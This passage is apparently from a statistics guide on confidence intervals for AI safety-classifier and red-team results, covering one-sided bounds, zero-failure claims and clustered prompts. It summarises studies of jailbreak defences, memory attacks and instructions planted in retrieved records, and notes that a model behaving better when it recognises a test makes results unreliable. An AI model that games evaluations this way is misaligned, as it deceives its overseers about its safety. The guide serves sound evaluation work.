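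*Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard, 2021) gives a medical example. A study had reported one complication among 225 low-risk patients with blood clots in the lungs, with a 95% interval of 0% to 1.3%. Gillibert and colleagues inferred from these limits that the study had used a bootstrap. They supposed that the true rate was 2.18%, the upper end of the mid-P interval for the same data. At that rate, the bootstrap interval would have two-sided coverage of 94.6%, close to the nominal 95%, but it would lie wholly below the true rate in 4.3% of studies and wholly above it in 1.1%. It would therefore understate the risk about four times as often as it overstated it.

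That calculation holds the true rate fixed. True rates vary somewhat from study to study, so Gillibert and colleagues also averaged each tail error over a narrow spread of true rates. The probability of understating the complication rate then rose to 7.4%, about three times the nominal 2.5%.

### Which methods give reliable one-sided bounds

Skewness causes the imbalance: when the true rate is near 100%, the distribution of scores has a long tail on the low side. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, point out that a two-sided interval can still keep its coverage close to the stated level because the errors at its two ends offset each other. A one-sided bound has only one end, so its error is not offset.

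Statistician Tony Cai derived a bound that corrects for skewness directly. The Wilson formula in effect adds z²/2 detections and z²/2 misses to the data. Cai's adds z²/3 + 1/6 of each and also adjusts the width slightly. For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645, so Wilson adds 1.35 of each and Cai adds 1.07. Compared with Cai's bound, Wilson slightly overcorrects, while Wald adds nothing and so makes no correction. Cai's lower bound for A is 90.4%, close to the mid-P and Jeffreys bounds.

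Liu and Kott calculated the coverage of nominal 95% one-sided bounds from ten methods, for samples of 30 and true rates from 0.1% to 99.9%. Cai's bound and one of their own did best, with coverage near 95% at almost all true rates. However, the coverage of Cai's lower bound fell to 88% just below a true rate of 93.5%, and the coverage of their own fell to 90.1%. The coverage of the Clopper–Pearson lower bound never fell below 95%. It was 100% for true rates of 90.5% or more, because no score out of 30 can put the bound above those rates.

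One-sided coverage also jumps as the true rate changes, so Garthwaite and colleagues call an interval "locally correct" if this coverage averages at least the nominal level between each jump and the next. Mid-P intervals meet this criterion at all the usual confidence levels for tests of up to 200 items, and Clopper–Pearson intervals always meet it. Wald, Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Jeffreys intervals don't.

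They also prove the stronger result that, at every true rate, mid-P's one-sided coverage is at least as close to the nominal level as that of any other sensible method that doesn't add random draws. The table shows the typical (root mean square) distance of coverage from the nominal level in tests with 50 trials, for one-sided 97.5% upper limits, which are the upper ends of two-sided 95% intervals.

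| Method | Typical distance from 97.5% coverage |
|---|---|
| Mid-P | 0.7 points |
| Jeffreys | 0.8 points |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.9 points |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.0 points |
| Wilson | 1.1 points |
| Wald | 9.8 points |

The ranking from the previous section changes when each end of the interval is assessed separately. Agresti and Coull found that Wilson's two-sided coverage was closer to nominal than Clopper–Pearson's, but Wilson does slightly worse on one-sided coverage. Its one-sided coverage also sometimes falls below nominal, while Clopper–Pearson's never does.

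Gillibert and colleagues compared 55 methods in detail and reached a similar conclusion. They recommend mid-P in nearly all cases, and Clopper–Pearson where a protocol or regulation sets the rate to beat. Jeffreys performed about as well as mid-P, but they didn't recommend it because the version they tested relies on ad hoc changes for extreme scores. They accept a Wald interval only when there are more than 40 successes and more than 40 failures. A classifier that misses 5% of attacks would need more than 800 prompts to meet that condition, and A has only 5 misses.

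The Wilson interval is a good default for routine reporting, where the range is meant to show roughly where the rate lies. If a decision depends on one end of the interval, Clopper–Pearson or mid-P is the better choice.

### Two-sided intervals whose ends are not bounds

An analyst can replace the two one-sided tests behind Clopper–Pearson with a single two-sided test whose total error is at most 5%. For each candidate rate, one version of this test ranks the possible scores from most to least probable under that rate, then accepts them in that order until their total probability is at least 95%. The interval contains every candidate rate whose accepted scores include the observed score.

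Intervals of this kind still guarantee at least 95% coverage and are usually shorter. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) compared the Clopper–Pearson interval with the Blyth–Still interval, which uses a single test. With ten trials, the Blyth–Still interval was 6.5% shorter on average.

The single-test method gives shorter intervals because it doesn't have to split the 5% error evenly between low and high scores. Near 0% or 100%, the whole 5% can fall on one side. For example, if A's true rate were 98.0%, scores of 95 or less would have a probability of 5%. A perfect score would have a probability of 13%, which is too large to reject, so all the error is in the low scores. The method therefore sets A's upper limit at 98.0%, which is exactly the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound. The upper end of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson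 interval is 98.4%.

A reader who applied the conversion rule would treat 98.0% as a 97.5% bound and assume half the actual error rate. Agresti and Min warn against this reading. They generally recommend the single-test method, but after a referee's comment they made an exception for studies where only one end of the interval matters, such as a trial that must show a new treatment is better than the standard one.

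Gillibert and colleagues put more weight on the exception. If someone uses the upper end of an unequal-tailed 95% interval to claim that a treatment is safe, the actual risk of error is unknown and could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. They found that the error at one end could reach 5% for Blaker's interval, a popular single-test method, but never exceeded 2.5% for Clopper–Pearson. Safety results seem to call for equal tails, even though the interval is a few percent wider, because overestimating a detection rate has such different consequences from underestimating it.

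The same caution applies to intervals for the difference between two rates. Laud notes in *Equal-tailed confidence intervals for comparison of rates* that most methods for these have some systematic imbalance, so a 95% interval won't necessarily have a 2.5% error rate at each end.

### When to report a one-sided bound

A one-sided bound suits a requirement that sets only a minimum or only a maximum and was written down before the test. A minimum detection rate calls for a lower bound, and a maximum false positive rate calls for an upper bound. In either case, only one kind of error could lead to a wrong approval, so it makes sense to allow for only that kind. Agresti and Min suggest that many statisticians hesitate to use one-sided bounds because textbooks seldom cover them, although they do cover one-sided tests.

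Which bound to use depends on the burden of proof as well as the direction of the requirement. A strict regulator approves a classifier only if its one-sided lower bound exceeds the required rate, while a lenient one rejects it only if its one-sided upper bound is below that rate. Lu applies the lenient rule to a detector that should have a true detection rate of at least 95% and is tested in 20 trials. The detector passes with 17 or more detections. A detector with a true rate of 90% would also pass 87% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% would pass 41% of the time, so the lenient rule mostly protects the manufacturer.

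The confidence level also needs to be stated, because some fields set the one-sided error at 2.5% so that the verdict always agrees with a two-sided 95% interval, and others allow 5%. A complete version of the contract clause would be "the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound must be at least 89%". A passes under this clause but would fail if the level were 97.5%.

A two-sided interval is better for most other purposes. A lower bound of 89.8% could come from 95 detections in 100 prompts or from about 914 in 1,000. The first classifier might be excellent, but the second almost certainly has a detection rate below 94%. An operator who relies on a lower bound can still publish the two-sided interval next to it, with a separate label for each.

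### Choosing the side after seeing the data

The levels above hold only if the analyst chooses the side without looking at the result. In 1998 the physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins showed what happens otherwise, using the example of an experimenter who measures a quantity that can't be negative. If the measurement is less than three standard errors above zero, the experimenter reports a one-sided 90% upper limit. If it is higher, the experimenter announces a discovery and reports a two-sided 90% interval.

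Suppose the true value is two standard errors above zero. The upper limit is the measurement plus 1.28 standard errors, so it falls below the true value when the measurement is under 0.72 standard errors, which happens 10% of the time. The two-sided interval extends 1.64 standard errors either way, so it lies entirely above the true value when the measurement is over 3.64 standard errors, which happens another 5% of the time. The supposed 90% intervals therefore have 85% coverage, even though each formula is correct on its own. Feldman and Cousins called choosing between the formulas based on the data "flip-flopping", and they proposed a single procedure that moves from one-sided to two-sided results automatically while keeping its coverage.

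A safety team could make the same mistake with a benchmark. Suppose it publishes a one-sided 95% lower bound when a classifier scores 90 or more out of 100, to show how good it is, and a one-sided 95% upper bound when it scores less, to show how bad it is. If the true rate is 90%, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is above it for scores of 96 or more, which have a probability of 2.4%, and the upper bound is below it for scores of 84 or less, which have a probability of 4.0%. Coverage is therefore 93.6%, less than the 95% minimum that the method normally guarantees. In larger tests, coverage for a classifier whose true rate is at the dividing line would approach 90%, because the probability of each one-sided error would get closer to 5%.

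In a milder version, the direction stays the same. A developer plans a two-sided interval for A, finds that its lower limit of 88.7% misses the 89% requirement, and switches to the one-sided lower bound of 89.8%. A developer willing to switch is in effect using the one-sided 95% rule from the start. The risk of passing a classifier whose true rate is just below 89% is therefore up to 5%, while the original plan allowed at most 2.5%. A 5% risk may be acceptable, but the developer should have chosen it before the test.

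### Software settings

The Python libraries SciPy and statsmodels and the statistical language R all return two-sided 95% intervals by default, but they differ in how a user asks for one-sided limits. The calls below all apply the Clopper–Pearson method to A's result.

| Call | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy: `binomtest(95, 100).proportion_ci()` | 88.7% to 98.4% | Two-sided 95% interval |
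| SciPy: `binomtest(95, 100, alternative='greater').proportion_ci()` | 89.8% to 100% | One-sided 95% lower bound |
| R: `binom.test(95, 100)` | 88.7% to 98.4% | Two-sided 95% interval |
| R: `binom.test(95, 100, alternative = "greater")` | 89.8% to 100% | One-sided 95% lower bound |
| statsmodels: `proportion_confint(95, 100, method='beta')` | 88.7% to 98.4% | Two-sided 95% interval |
| statsmodels: `proportion_confint(95, 100, alpha=0.10, method='beta')` | 89.8% to 98.0% | Two-sided 90% interval; each end is a one-sided 95% bound |

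The setting "greater" is confusing because it produces a lower bound. It refers to the hypothesis that the true rate is greater than some reference value, and a lower bound is the evidence for that. The setting "less" gives an upper bound, here 98.0%, with an interval of 0% to 98.0%. SciPy users choose the side when they run the test, before they request the interval, so someone who copies only the code that requests the interval can easily miss the setting.

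One-sided output still has two numbers, so a careless author may report "89.8% to 100%" as a two-sided interval. Readers can recognize the error from the upper limit of 100%, because A missed five prompts, which would be impossible if its true rate were 100%.

In statsmodels, `alpha` is the total error of a two-sided interval, so a user who wants one-sided 95% bounds must double it from 0.05 to 0.10. This works for `method='beta'`, which is Clopper–Pearson, but not for `method='binom_test'`, which uses a single two-sided test. The default method is `'normal'`, the Wald interval, which gives A a lower limit of 90.7%.

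SciPy's `proportion_ci` computes Wilson bounds with `method='wilson'`. R's `prop.test` computes them with `correct = FALSE`, because by default it applies a continuity correction that widens the interval. With `alternative` set to "greater", both give A a lower bound of 90.1%.

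## Zero failures and perfect scores

Suppose classifier A had detected all 100 harmful prompts instead of 95. Its observed miss rate would be 0%, but its true miss rate could easily be higher. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful prompts has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 of them, and one that misses 2% has a 13% chance. A report of "no failures" therefore needs to include an upper limit on the failure rate. The Wald interval can't provide one because it has zero width when no failures are observed.

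### The exact limits and the rule of three

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An equal-tailed two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at its upper end, so its upper limit is

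p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

These are the Clopper–Pearson limits for a count of zero. The lower limit is 0 because a classifier that never fails would always produce a count of zero.

Taking logarithms makes both limits easy to estimate mentally. The one-sided equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. The two-sided limit is about 3.7/n, since ln 0.025 is −3.689.

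| Upper limit for 0 misses in 100 | Miss rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 2.95% | 97.05% |
| 3/n | 3.00% | 97.00% |
| Exact, two-sided 95% | 3.62% | 96.38% |
| 3.7/n | 3.70% | 96.30% |
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 3.70% | 96.30% |

The Wilson upper limit for a zero count simplifies to z²/(n + z²), here 3.84/103.84. It matches 3.7/n only because n is 100, and in larger tests it is closer to 3.84/n. The one-sided Wilson limit, with z = 1.645, is 2.63%. This is too low, because a classifier with that miss rate would get a perfect score 6.9% of the time, more than the 5% a one-sided 95% bound should allow. The exact formula is just as easy to calculate, so there is little reason to use Wilson for a one-sided zero-failure claim.

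Statisticians call the 3/n shortcut the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the reasoning in a 1983 medical paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Reference works often call the range from 0 to 3/n a 95% confidence interval, which many readers will take to be two-sided, but 3/n is a one-sided 95% upper bound. An equal-tailed two-sided interval with 3/n as its upper end would be a 90% interval.

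A reader can usually tell which version a paper used by multiplying the reported limit by the number of trials. In a test of 100 or more trials, a product near 3 indicates a one-sided 95% bound, and one between 3.6 and 3.9 indicates a two-sided interval. Smaller tests need the exact formulas because the shortcuts give limits that are too high. With 10 trials, 3/n gives 30%, but the exact one-sided limit is 25.9%.

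### Does a zero count justify a one-sided limit?

An analyst who planned a two-sided interval for A and then saw no misses might be tempted to report 2.95% instead of 3.62%. The lower end is already at zero, which can't be too high, so reserving 2.5% of the error for that end seems wasteful.

*Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, by Looney and McCracken, describes a dentist who tested whether three dental devices interfered with a neurostimulator. The neurostimulator never failed in 70 trials. The dentist wanted a reasonable upper bound on the failure probability, so Looney and McCracken calculated one-sided 95% limits by eight methods. These ranged from 3.2% for mid-P to 5.8% for Agresti–Coull. Looney and McCracken preferred Clopper–Pearson, at 4.2%, partly because it has simple formulas for the limit and the required sample size. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit would have been 5.1%.

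Their example doesn't really settle the matter, because the dentist had already asked for an upper bound. It does show how easily the one-sided label can be dropped, since the text specifies a one-sided interval but the heading of the results table is only "95% C.I." The Agresti–Coull figure of 5.8% seems to mix the two versions. It can be reproduced by adding two successes and two failures, as for a two-sided 95% interval, and then using the one-sided multiplier of 1.645. Using the one-sided multiplier throughout gives a limit of 4.5%.

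Bayesian reasoning provides better support for putting all the error at the upper end. With a flat prior and no misses in 100 prompts, the most plausible miss rate is zero, and higher rates are steadily less plausible. The shortest range with a 95% probability of containing the true rate runs from 0 to 2.92%. An equal-tailed Bayesian interval starts at 0.03%, so it excludes zero even though A never missed.

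The argument for the two-sided limit is about coverage across all possible results. The lower end can't be wrong when there are no misses, but it can be when there are several. Suppose an analyst uses two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals but switches to a one-sided limit when the count is zero, which is a mild case of choosing the side after seeing the data. If A's true miss rate is just above 2.95%, there is a 5.0% chance of a perfect score, which puts the one-sided limit below the true rate, and a 1.0% chance of eight or more misses, which puts the whole two-sided interval above it. Coverage is therefore 94.0%, below the 95% that Clopper–Pearson guarantees.

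Switching to a one-sided limit when there are no misses also distorts comparisons. With one miss in 100, the two-sided upper limit is 5.4%. If a table compares this with the one-sided limit of 2.95% for a classifier with no misses, the difference is 2.5 points. It would be 1.8 points if both limits were two-sided, so the switch makes a single miss look more important than it is.

Feldman and Cousins's unified procedure is a middle position that avoids choosing a side after seeing the data. It gives an upper limit of about 3.1/n when no rare events occur. For a zero count, it allows nearly all the error at the upper end and still keeps 95% coverage overall, but the analyst must use it for every other count too.

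So a zero count alone doesn't justify switching to the one-sided limit. That limit is appropriate if the plan before seeing the results was to claim only "at most this often". Otherwise the two-sided limit is safer, and it is only about 23% higher. The Bayesian argument is sound on its own terms, but a result that relies on it should be labelled Bayesian.

### How many trials a zero-failure claim needs

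An analyst can plan a test by solving the same equations for n, the number of trials. To support a failure rate below p at 95% confidence, a test with no failures needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) trials for a one-sided bound or ln 0.025 / ln(1 − p) for a two-sided interval, rounded up.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials, one-sided 95% | Trials, two-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 36 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 72 |
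| Below 1% | 299 | 368 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

Claiming a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. A perfect score on 100 prompts supports a miss rate below 5% under either version but is far from supporting one below 1%.

These are minimum sizes, and a good classifier can easily fail such a test. If the requirement is a miss rate below 1% and the classifier's true rate is 0.1%, it has a 74% chance of completing 299 prompts without a miss and a 69% chance with 368. At a true miss rate of 0.5%, which also meets the requirement, the chances are only 22% and 16%. A developer can plan for one permitted miss, but the one-sided claim then requires 473 prompts.

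### Three zero counts from 2026

In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a method for evaluating AI systems whose behaviour determines what data the evaluator sees. They ran it on a simulated system of 24 components, 20 of which produced enough data to assess. The rate at which the method wrongly reported a stable fault in a healthy component was 0 out of 20.

Before the final run, Zhu and Chang had set a tolerance of 20% for the one-sided exact 95% upper bound. The bound was 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, so the method passed. It would also have passed with the two-sided limit of 16.8%. If the tolerance had been 15%, the verdict would have depended on which of the two bounds they used. With 20 components, only a perfect result could pass, because a single false report would have raised the one-sided bound to 21.6%.

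The paper also gives the 16.8%, as the upper end of a two-sided interval for a different check that also produced 0 of 20. Both labels are correct, but someone who compared only the numbers would think the second result was less certain. A finer breakdown found no false reports in 54 combinations of component and operating condition, with an upper limit of 5.4%. Zhu and Chang treat this as descriptive because many of the 54 combinations involve the same components.

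In a larger example, *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety guard that compares incoming requests with a memory of earlier attacks to decide whether to let them through. The guard admitted none of 320 harmful prompts disguised with FlipAttack, which scrambles the characters of a request. The main results table reports this as 0.0%. An appendix gives a Wilson 95% interval with an upper limit of 1.2% and warns against reading the 0.0 as a guarantee.

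The appendix's intervals aren't labelled as one-sided or two-sided, but the printed upper limit of 1.2% for 0 failures in 320 trials must be two-sided. The Wilson formula gives 1.19% with the two-sided multiplier of 1.96, and 0.84% with the one-sided multiplier of 1.645. The choice affects whether the result supports a failure rate below 1%, which requires 299 trials without a failure under the exact one-sided limit and 368 under the exact two-sided limit. For 320 trials, those limits are 0.93% and 1.15%, so a developer could advertise "below 1%, with 95% confidence" only by using the one-sided limit.

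In the run used to calculate the intervals, the same guard admitted one of 320 prompts disguised by another method, ReNeLLM. The Wilson interval for that result is 0.1% to 1.7%, so it is barely distinguishable from the result of zero. Choi and colleagues ran the guard three times on each set but didn't pool the runs, because repeated decisions on the same prompts are not independent trials.

In their tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, a competing guard called TrustAgent let through none of 176 harmful tasks disguised with FlipAttack, so the Wilson upper limit on its failure rate is 2.1%. This zero is less impressive because TrustAgent also refused 81% of the harmless tasks.

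The third example is a unanimous vote. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some defences against them make several randomly altered copies of a prompt and take a majority vote on the results. To certify the outcome, the defender must show that a random copy would give the winning verdict more than half the time. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six such defences and related filters, calculates how many votes this takes.

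If all N copies vote the same way, the lower end of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.025^(1/N). This is 47.8% for five votes and 54.1% for six, so certification, which requires a lower bound above 50%, needs at least six votes. With a one-sided 95% lower bound, which is 0.05^(1/N), five votes would be enough, because the bound is 54.9%. Equivalently, the probability that five fair coins all land heads is 3.1%, which is below the one-sided threshold of 5% but above the two-sided threshold of 2.5%. For six coins, the probability is 1.6%, which is below both.

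Pratap and colleagues call the limit a "one-sided" bound in one section and give its significance level as two-sided 0.05. Together, these describe a one-sided 97.5% bound. Certification depends only on the lower limit, so a defender could reasonably have chosen a one-sided 95% bound in advance and saved one model call per prompt by using five copies instead of six. The defences in the audit used seven or ten copies, so this difference didn't affect them. With seven copies, a single dissenting vote prevents certification under either bound.

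Such a vote also covers only random copies of a single prompt, so it doesn't bound the defence's failure rate on other prompts. The certificate depends on further assumptions about how the attack works, and Pratap and colleagues found that jailbreaks written in ordinary language, such as role-play scenarios, violated them.

### What a clean red-team result can prove

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind about the model. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model's harm rate is some value p, which would be too high, with the hypothesis that it is half of p. Kaur chose half because Kaur regards a 50% reduction as the improvement safety reports most often claim.

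A clean result is more probable if the lower rate is true. The ratio of the two probabilities is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

and multiplying the prior odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. Take a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If p is 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds to about a fourteenth. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still put a 44% probability on the higher rate.

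Kaur then fixes the largest feasible number of trials, N, and asks how common the harm must be for a clean result to reduce the odds to a chosen fraction τ. With the lower rate written as r times the higher one, the boundary is approximately

p = −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

For 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 72,000. If the harm is rarer than that, even 100,000 clean trials won't halve the odds. Kaur argues that evaluators should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur notes that base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse are contested and largely unmeasured, and doesn't claim that any particular harm is below the boundary.

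The boundary depends heavily on the chosen standard. Halving the odds is a weak requirement for certifying a dangerous capability. If a clean result must cut them by a factor of 100, the boundary rises to about 1 in 11,000. Kaur derives that stricter standard for a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The boundary also depends on the assumed budget of 100,000 trials, and ten times as many trials would lower it tenfold.

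The rule of three is a special case of this formula. If the alternative is a model that never causes the harm, r is 0, and with τ = 0.05 the boundary becomes 3/N. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and dates from the 1983 paper. The analysis adds a way to calculate, before the test, which claims a clean result could support.

Kaur also reports ordinary confidence limits and labels them well. For no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.57%, and for none in 2,100 it is 0.14%. The two-sided limits are 0.71% and 0.18%, and the methods section gives both formulas. Kaur makes one small slip, giving 298 as the number of clean trials needed to rule out a 1% rate at the 5% level. At that rate, the probability of 298 clean trials is still 5.004%, so the paper's formula, which rounds up, gives 299.

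Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts, this holds for harm rates above about 0.13%, and at 1% the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But a model with a 1% harm rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis. Kaur's formula implies that the two results favour opposite hypotheses only when the harm rate is below about 0.27%.

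### What the calculation leaves out

The formula accounts only for the number of trials. Kaur says a safety claim also requires that the test prompts represent the prompts the model will receive in use, and that good results carry over to other wordings and new attacks. Without some link between the test and real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. A model could fail every time on a type of request that is common among users but absent from the test.

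Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a text-similarity measure, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another but only 0.06 with the real queries. The benchmarks therefore differ from ordinary traffic, as expected for collections of harmful requests. It matters more whether they resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with.

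The calculation also assumes that the grading is accurate and the trials are independent. The harm rate in the formula is the rate the grader would record, so a lenient grader makes zero failures more likely. Groups of similar prompts also make zero failures more likely than the formula assumes. The next section covers both problems. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would also make the result unreliable, and adding prompts wouldn't fix that.

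Skilled red-teaming could provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then provide about as much evidence as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts the expert tries, because each attempt builds on the last.

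To use such a result, an evaluator needs to know how often the campaign succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the campaign's success rate against them. The evaluator also needs the success rate against acceptable models, which is harder to estimate. If a campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds, its failure against a new model is no evidence of safety.

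## When test items are not independent or the grader makes mistakes

Suppose the 100 harmful prompts in classifier A's test are 20 attacks, each worded in five ways. The Wilson formula still gives an interval of 88.8% to 97.8% for 95 detections. But the formula assumes 100 independent trials, and five wordings of one attack provide less information than five separate attacks, so the interval is too narrow for 95% confidence.

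### Many variants of one attack

A classifier that misses one wording of an attack will often miss the others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between attacks. If ρ is 0, results on variants of the same attack are no more alike than results on any other prompts. If ρ is 1, the classifier catches either all the variants of an attack or none. With a detection rate of 95% and ρ = 0.5, a classifier that has missed one variant has a 52.5% chance of missing the next variant of the same attack, instead of 5%.

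Let m be the number of variants per attack and v the variance of a single result. For m independent results, the variance of the total would be mv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of trials. In the example, m is 5 and ρ is 0.5, so the design effect is 3, and 100 prompts carry about as much information as 33 independent ones.

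With 33.3 trials in the Wilson formula, A's interval becomes 81.9% to 98.8%, nearly twice as wide as before. Under the normal approximation, an analyst who ignored the clustering would get intervals that contain the true rate only about 74% of the time.

The corrected interval is only approximate. The design effect adjusts the variance of the score but not the shape of its distribution, which is no longer binomial. The formula also assumes that every attack has the same number of variants, although using the average works reasonably well when the numbers differ. The biggest problem is that ρ is usually unknown, and A's five misses are too few to estimate it well.

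Adding more variants of each attack doesn't help much. With 20 attacks and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 20/0.5 = 40, even with a thousand variants of each. Anglin gives a similar example for 400 texts with an observed rate of 90% and ρ = 0.1. The 95% interval extends 4.3 points either way if each writer contributed 10 texts, but 9.3 points if each contributed 50.

Benchmark developers often generate many items from a smaller set of scenarios. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents, has 1,016 cases built from 235 scenario families. If the correlation between results in the same family (ρ) were 0.5, a rate pooled over all the cases would have an effective sample size of about 380. The paper reports its five types of attack separately, which should reduce the overlap among the cases behind each rate.

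### Several runs of the same prompt

If A is deterministic, running it ten times on the same 100 prompts will produce 950 detections in 1,000 trials. The Wilson formula then gives an interval of 93.5% to 96.2%. But every run of a prompt gives the same result, so ρ is 1, the design effect is 10, and the effective number of trials is still 100.

Chat models often vary their answers to the same prompt, so repeated runs add some information. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, five runs of each of 100 prompts give about as much information as 119 prompts run once each. A simple way to account for this correlation is to average each prompt's runs, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

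Repeated items can be hard to spot in a results table. Choi and colleagues tested safety guards against six attack methods on one set of behaviours. LlamaGuard3, a classifier with no memory of earlier attacks, wrongly refused 3.4% of the 320 harmless prompts under each of the six methods, so the table probably shows the same 11 refusals six times. Someone who pooled them as 66 refusals in 1,920 trials would calculate an interval of 2.7% to 4.3%, instead of the correct 1.9% to 6.0%.

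### Results pooled over models or seeds

Pooling results from several models causes the same problem when the models take the same test. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested attacks on an AI workflow that writes medical reports, running 20 scenarios for each kind of attack against five language models and pooling the results as 100 trials. Against a redesigned version of the workflow, attacks that planted instructions in retrieved records succeeded in 10% of trials, with a Wilson interval of 5.5% to 17.4%. If ρ within a scenario were 0.3, the effective number of trials would be 45 and the interval would be 4.2% to 22.1%.

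Kearns acknowledges that the trials aren't fully independent and repeats the comparison between the old and new workflows with the scenario as the unit of analysis. The p-value for the planted records rises from below 0.0001 to 0.002. For instructions hidden in patients' notes, it rises from 0.0009 to 0.039. Both improvements are still significant at the 5% level, but the evidence for the second is much weaker than in the pooled test. An interval for language models in general would be even wider, because it would rest on only five models.

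Random seeds, the starting values for random steps in training, work similarly. A developer who trains A with five seeds and tests each version on the same 100 prompts has 500 results but only 100 prompts. The spread between seeds shows how much the outcome depends on luck in training, but not how much it depends on which prompts were chosen.

### Intervals that allow for clusters

An analyst who knows which attack each prompt belongs to can estimate the extra uncertainty from the data. The main methods are clustered standard errors, the cluster bootstrap, an adjusted Wilson interval and hierarchical models.

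Miller recommends **clustered standard errors** for related questions. For each attack, the analyst subtracts the observed rate from every result, adds up the differences and squares the total. The analyst then adds the squares for all the attacks, takes the square root and divides it by the number of prompts to get the clustered standard error.

For A, the answer depends on where the five misses fall:

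| A's five misses | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|
| One in each of five attacks | 1.9 points |
| Three in one attack, two in another | 3.4 points |
| All in one attack | 4.9 points |

The ordinary standard error is 2.2 points in every case. A reader who sees only "95 of 100" can't tell which row applies. Clustered standard errors usually go into a Wald interval, so the interval still has zero width at a perfect score.

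The **cluster bootstrap** redraws whole attacks, with all their variants, rather than single prompts as the ordinary bootstrap does. It takes the middle 95% of the resulting detection rates as the interval. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the variants within each attack, which usually makes the interval wider.

Both versions work poorly when detection rates are high. If all of A's misses are in one attack, 36% of the draws omit that attack and produce a perfect score. The cluster bootstrap interval is then 85% to 100%, while a Wilson interval for 19 of 20 attacks is 76.4% to 99.1%. Anglin reduces this problem by adding an artificial cluster that contains one success and one failure.

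The **adjusted Wilson interval** uses the effective number of trials in place of n. Anglin also corrects for the number of clusters, because having few clusters gives a poor estimate of the variance. The correction multiplies the effective number of trials by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding multiplier from Student's t distribution. For 20 attacks, t is 2.093, which reduces A's 33.3 effective trials to 29.2 and widens the interval to 80.7% to 98.9%.

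**Hierarchical models** give each attack its own detection rate and treat those rates as draws from a distribution around an overall rate. A Bayesian analysis estimates the overall rate and the spread together, so the interval for the overall rate includes the uncertainty about how much detection rates differ between attacks.

### How well these methods cover the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues extended their simulation of independent questions to clustered ones. They gave each cluster its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall accuracy, and generated tests of up to 100 questions. The clustering was strong, with a median ρ of about 0.59. Intervals based on clustered standard errors had less than their nominal coverage in small tests, as did intervals from every method that ignored the clusters. Only the Bayesian hierarchical model had the right coverage at all test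 sizes.

That model had an advantage because it assumed the same structure that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of overall accuracy, and the model's coverage stayed close to nominal. But these checks don't show how it would perform if real attacks varied differently, for example if A caught nearly every attack completely and missed a few completely.

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data of this kind. Anglin's study, which partly fills that gap, simulated a classifier with an average rate of 90% and ρ of about 0.1, tested on texts from 5 to 50 people. With about 30 texts per person, unadjusted Agresti–Coull intervals contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Although the correlation is weak, the large clusters raise the design effect to about 4.2. The intervals were therefore about half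 as wide as they should have been, which implies coverage of about 66%.

The adjustments removed most of the shortfall. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, nominal 95% intervals had the following coverage.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull with effective number of trials | 93.0% |
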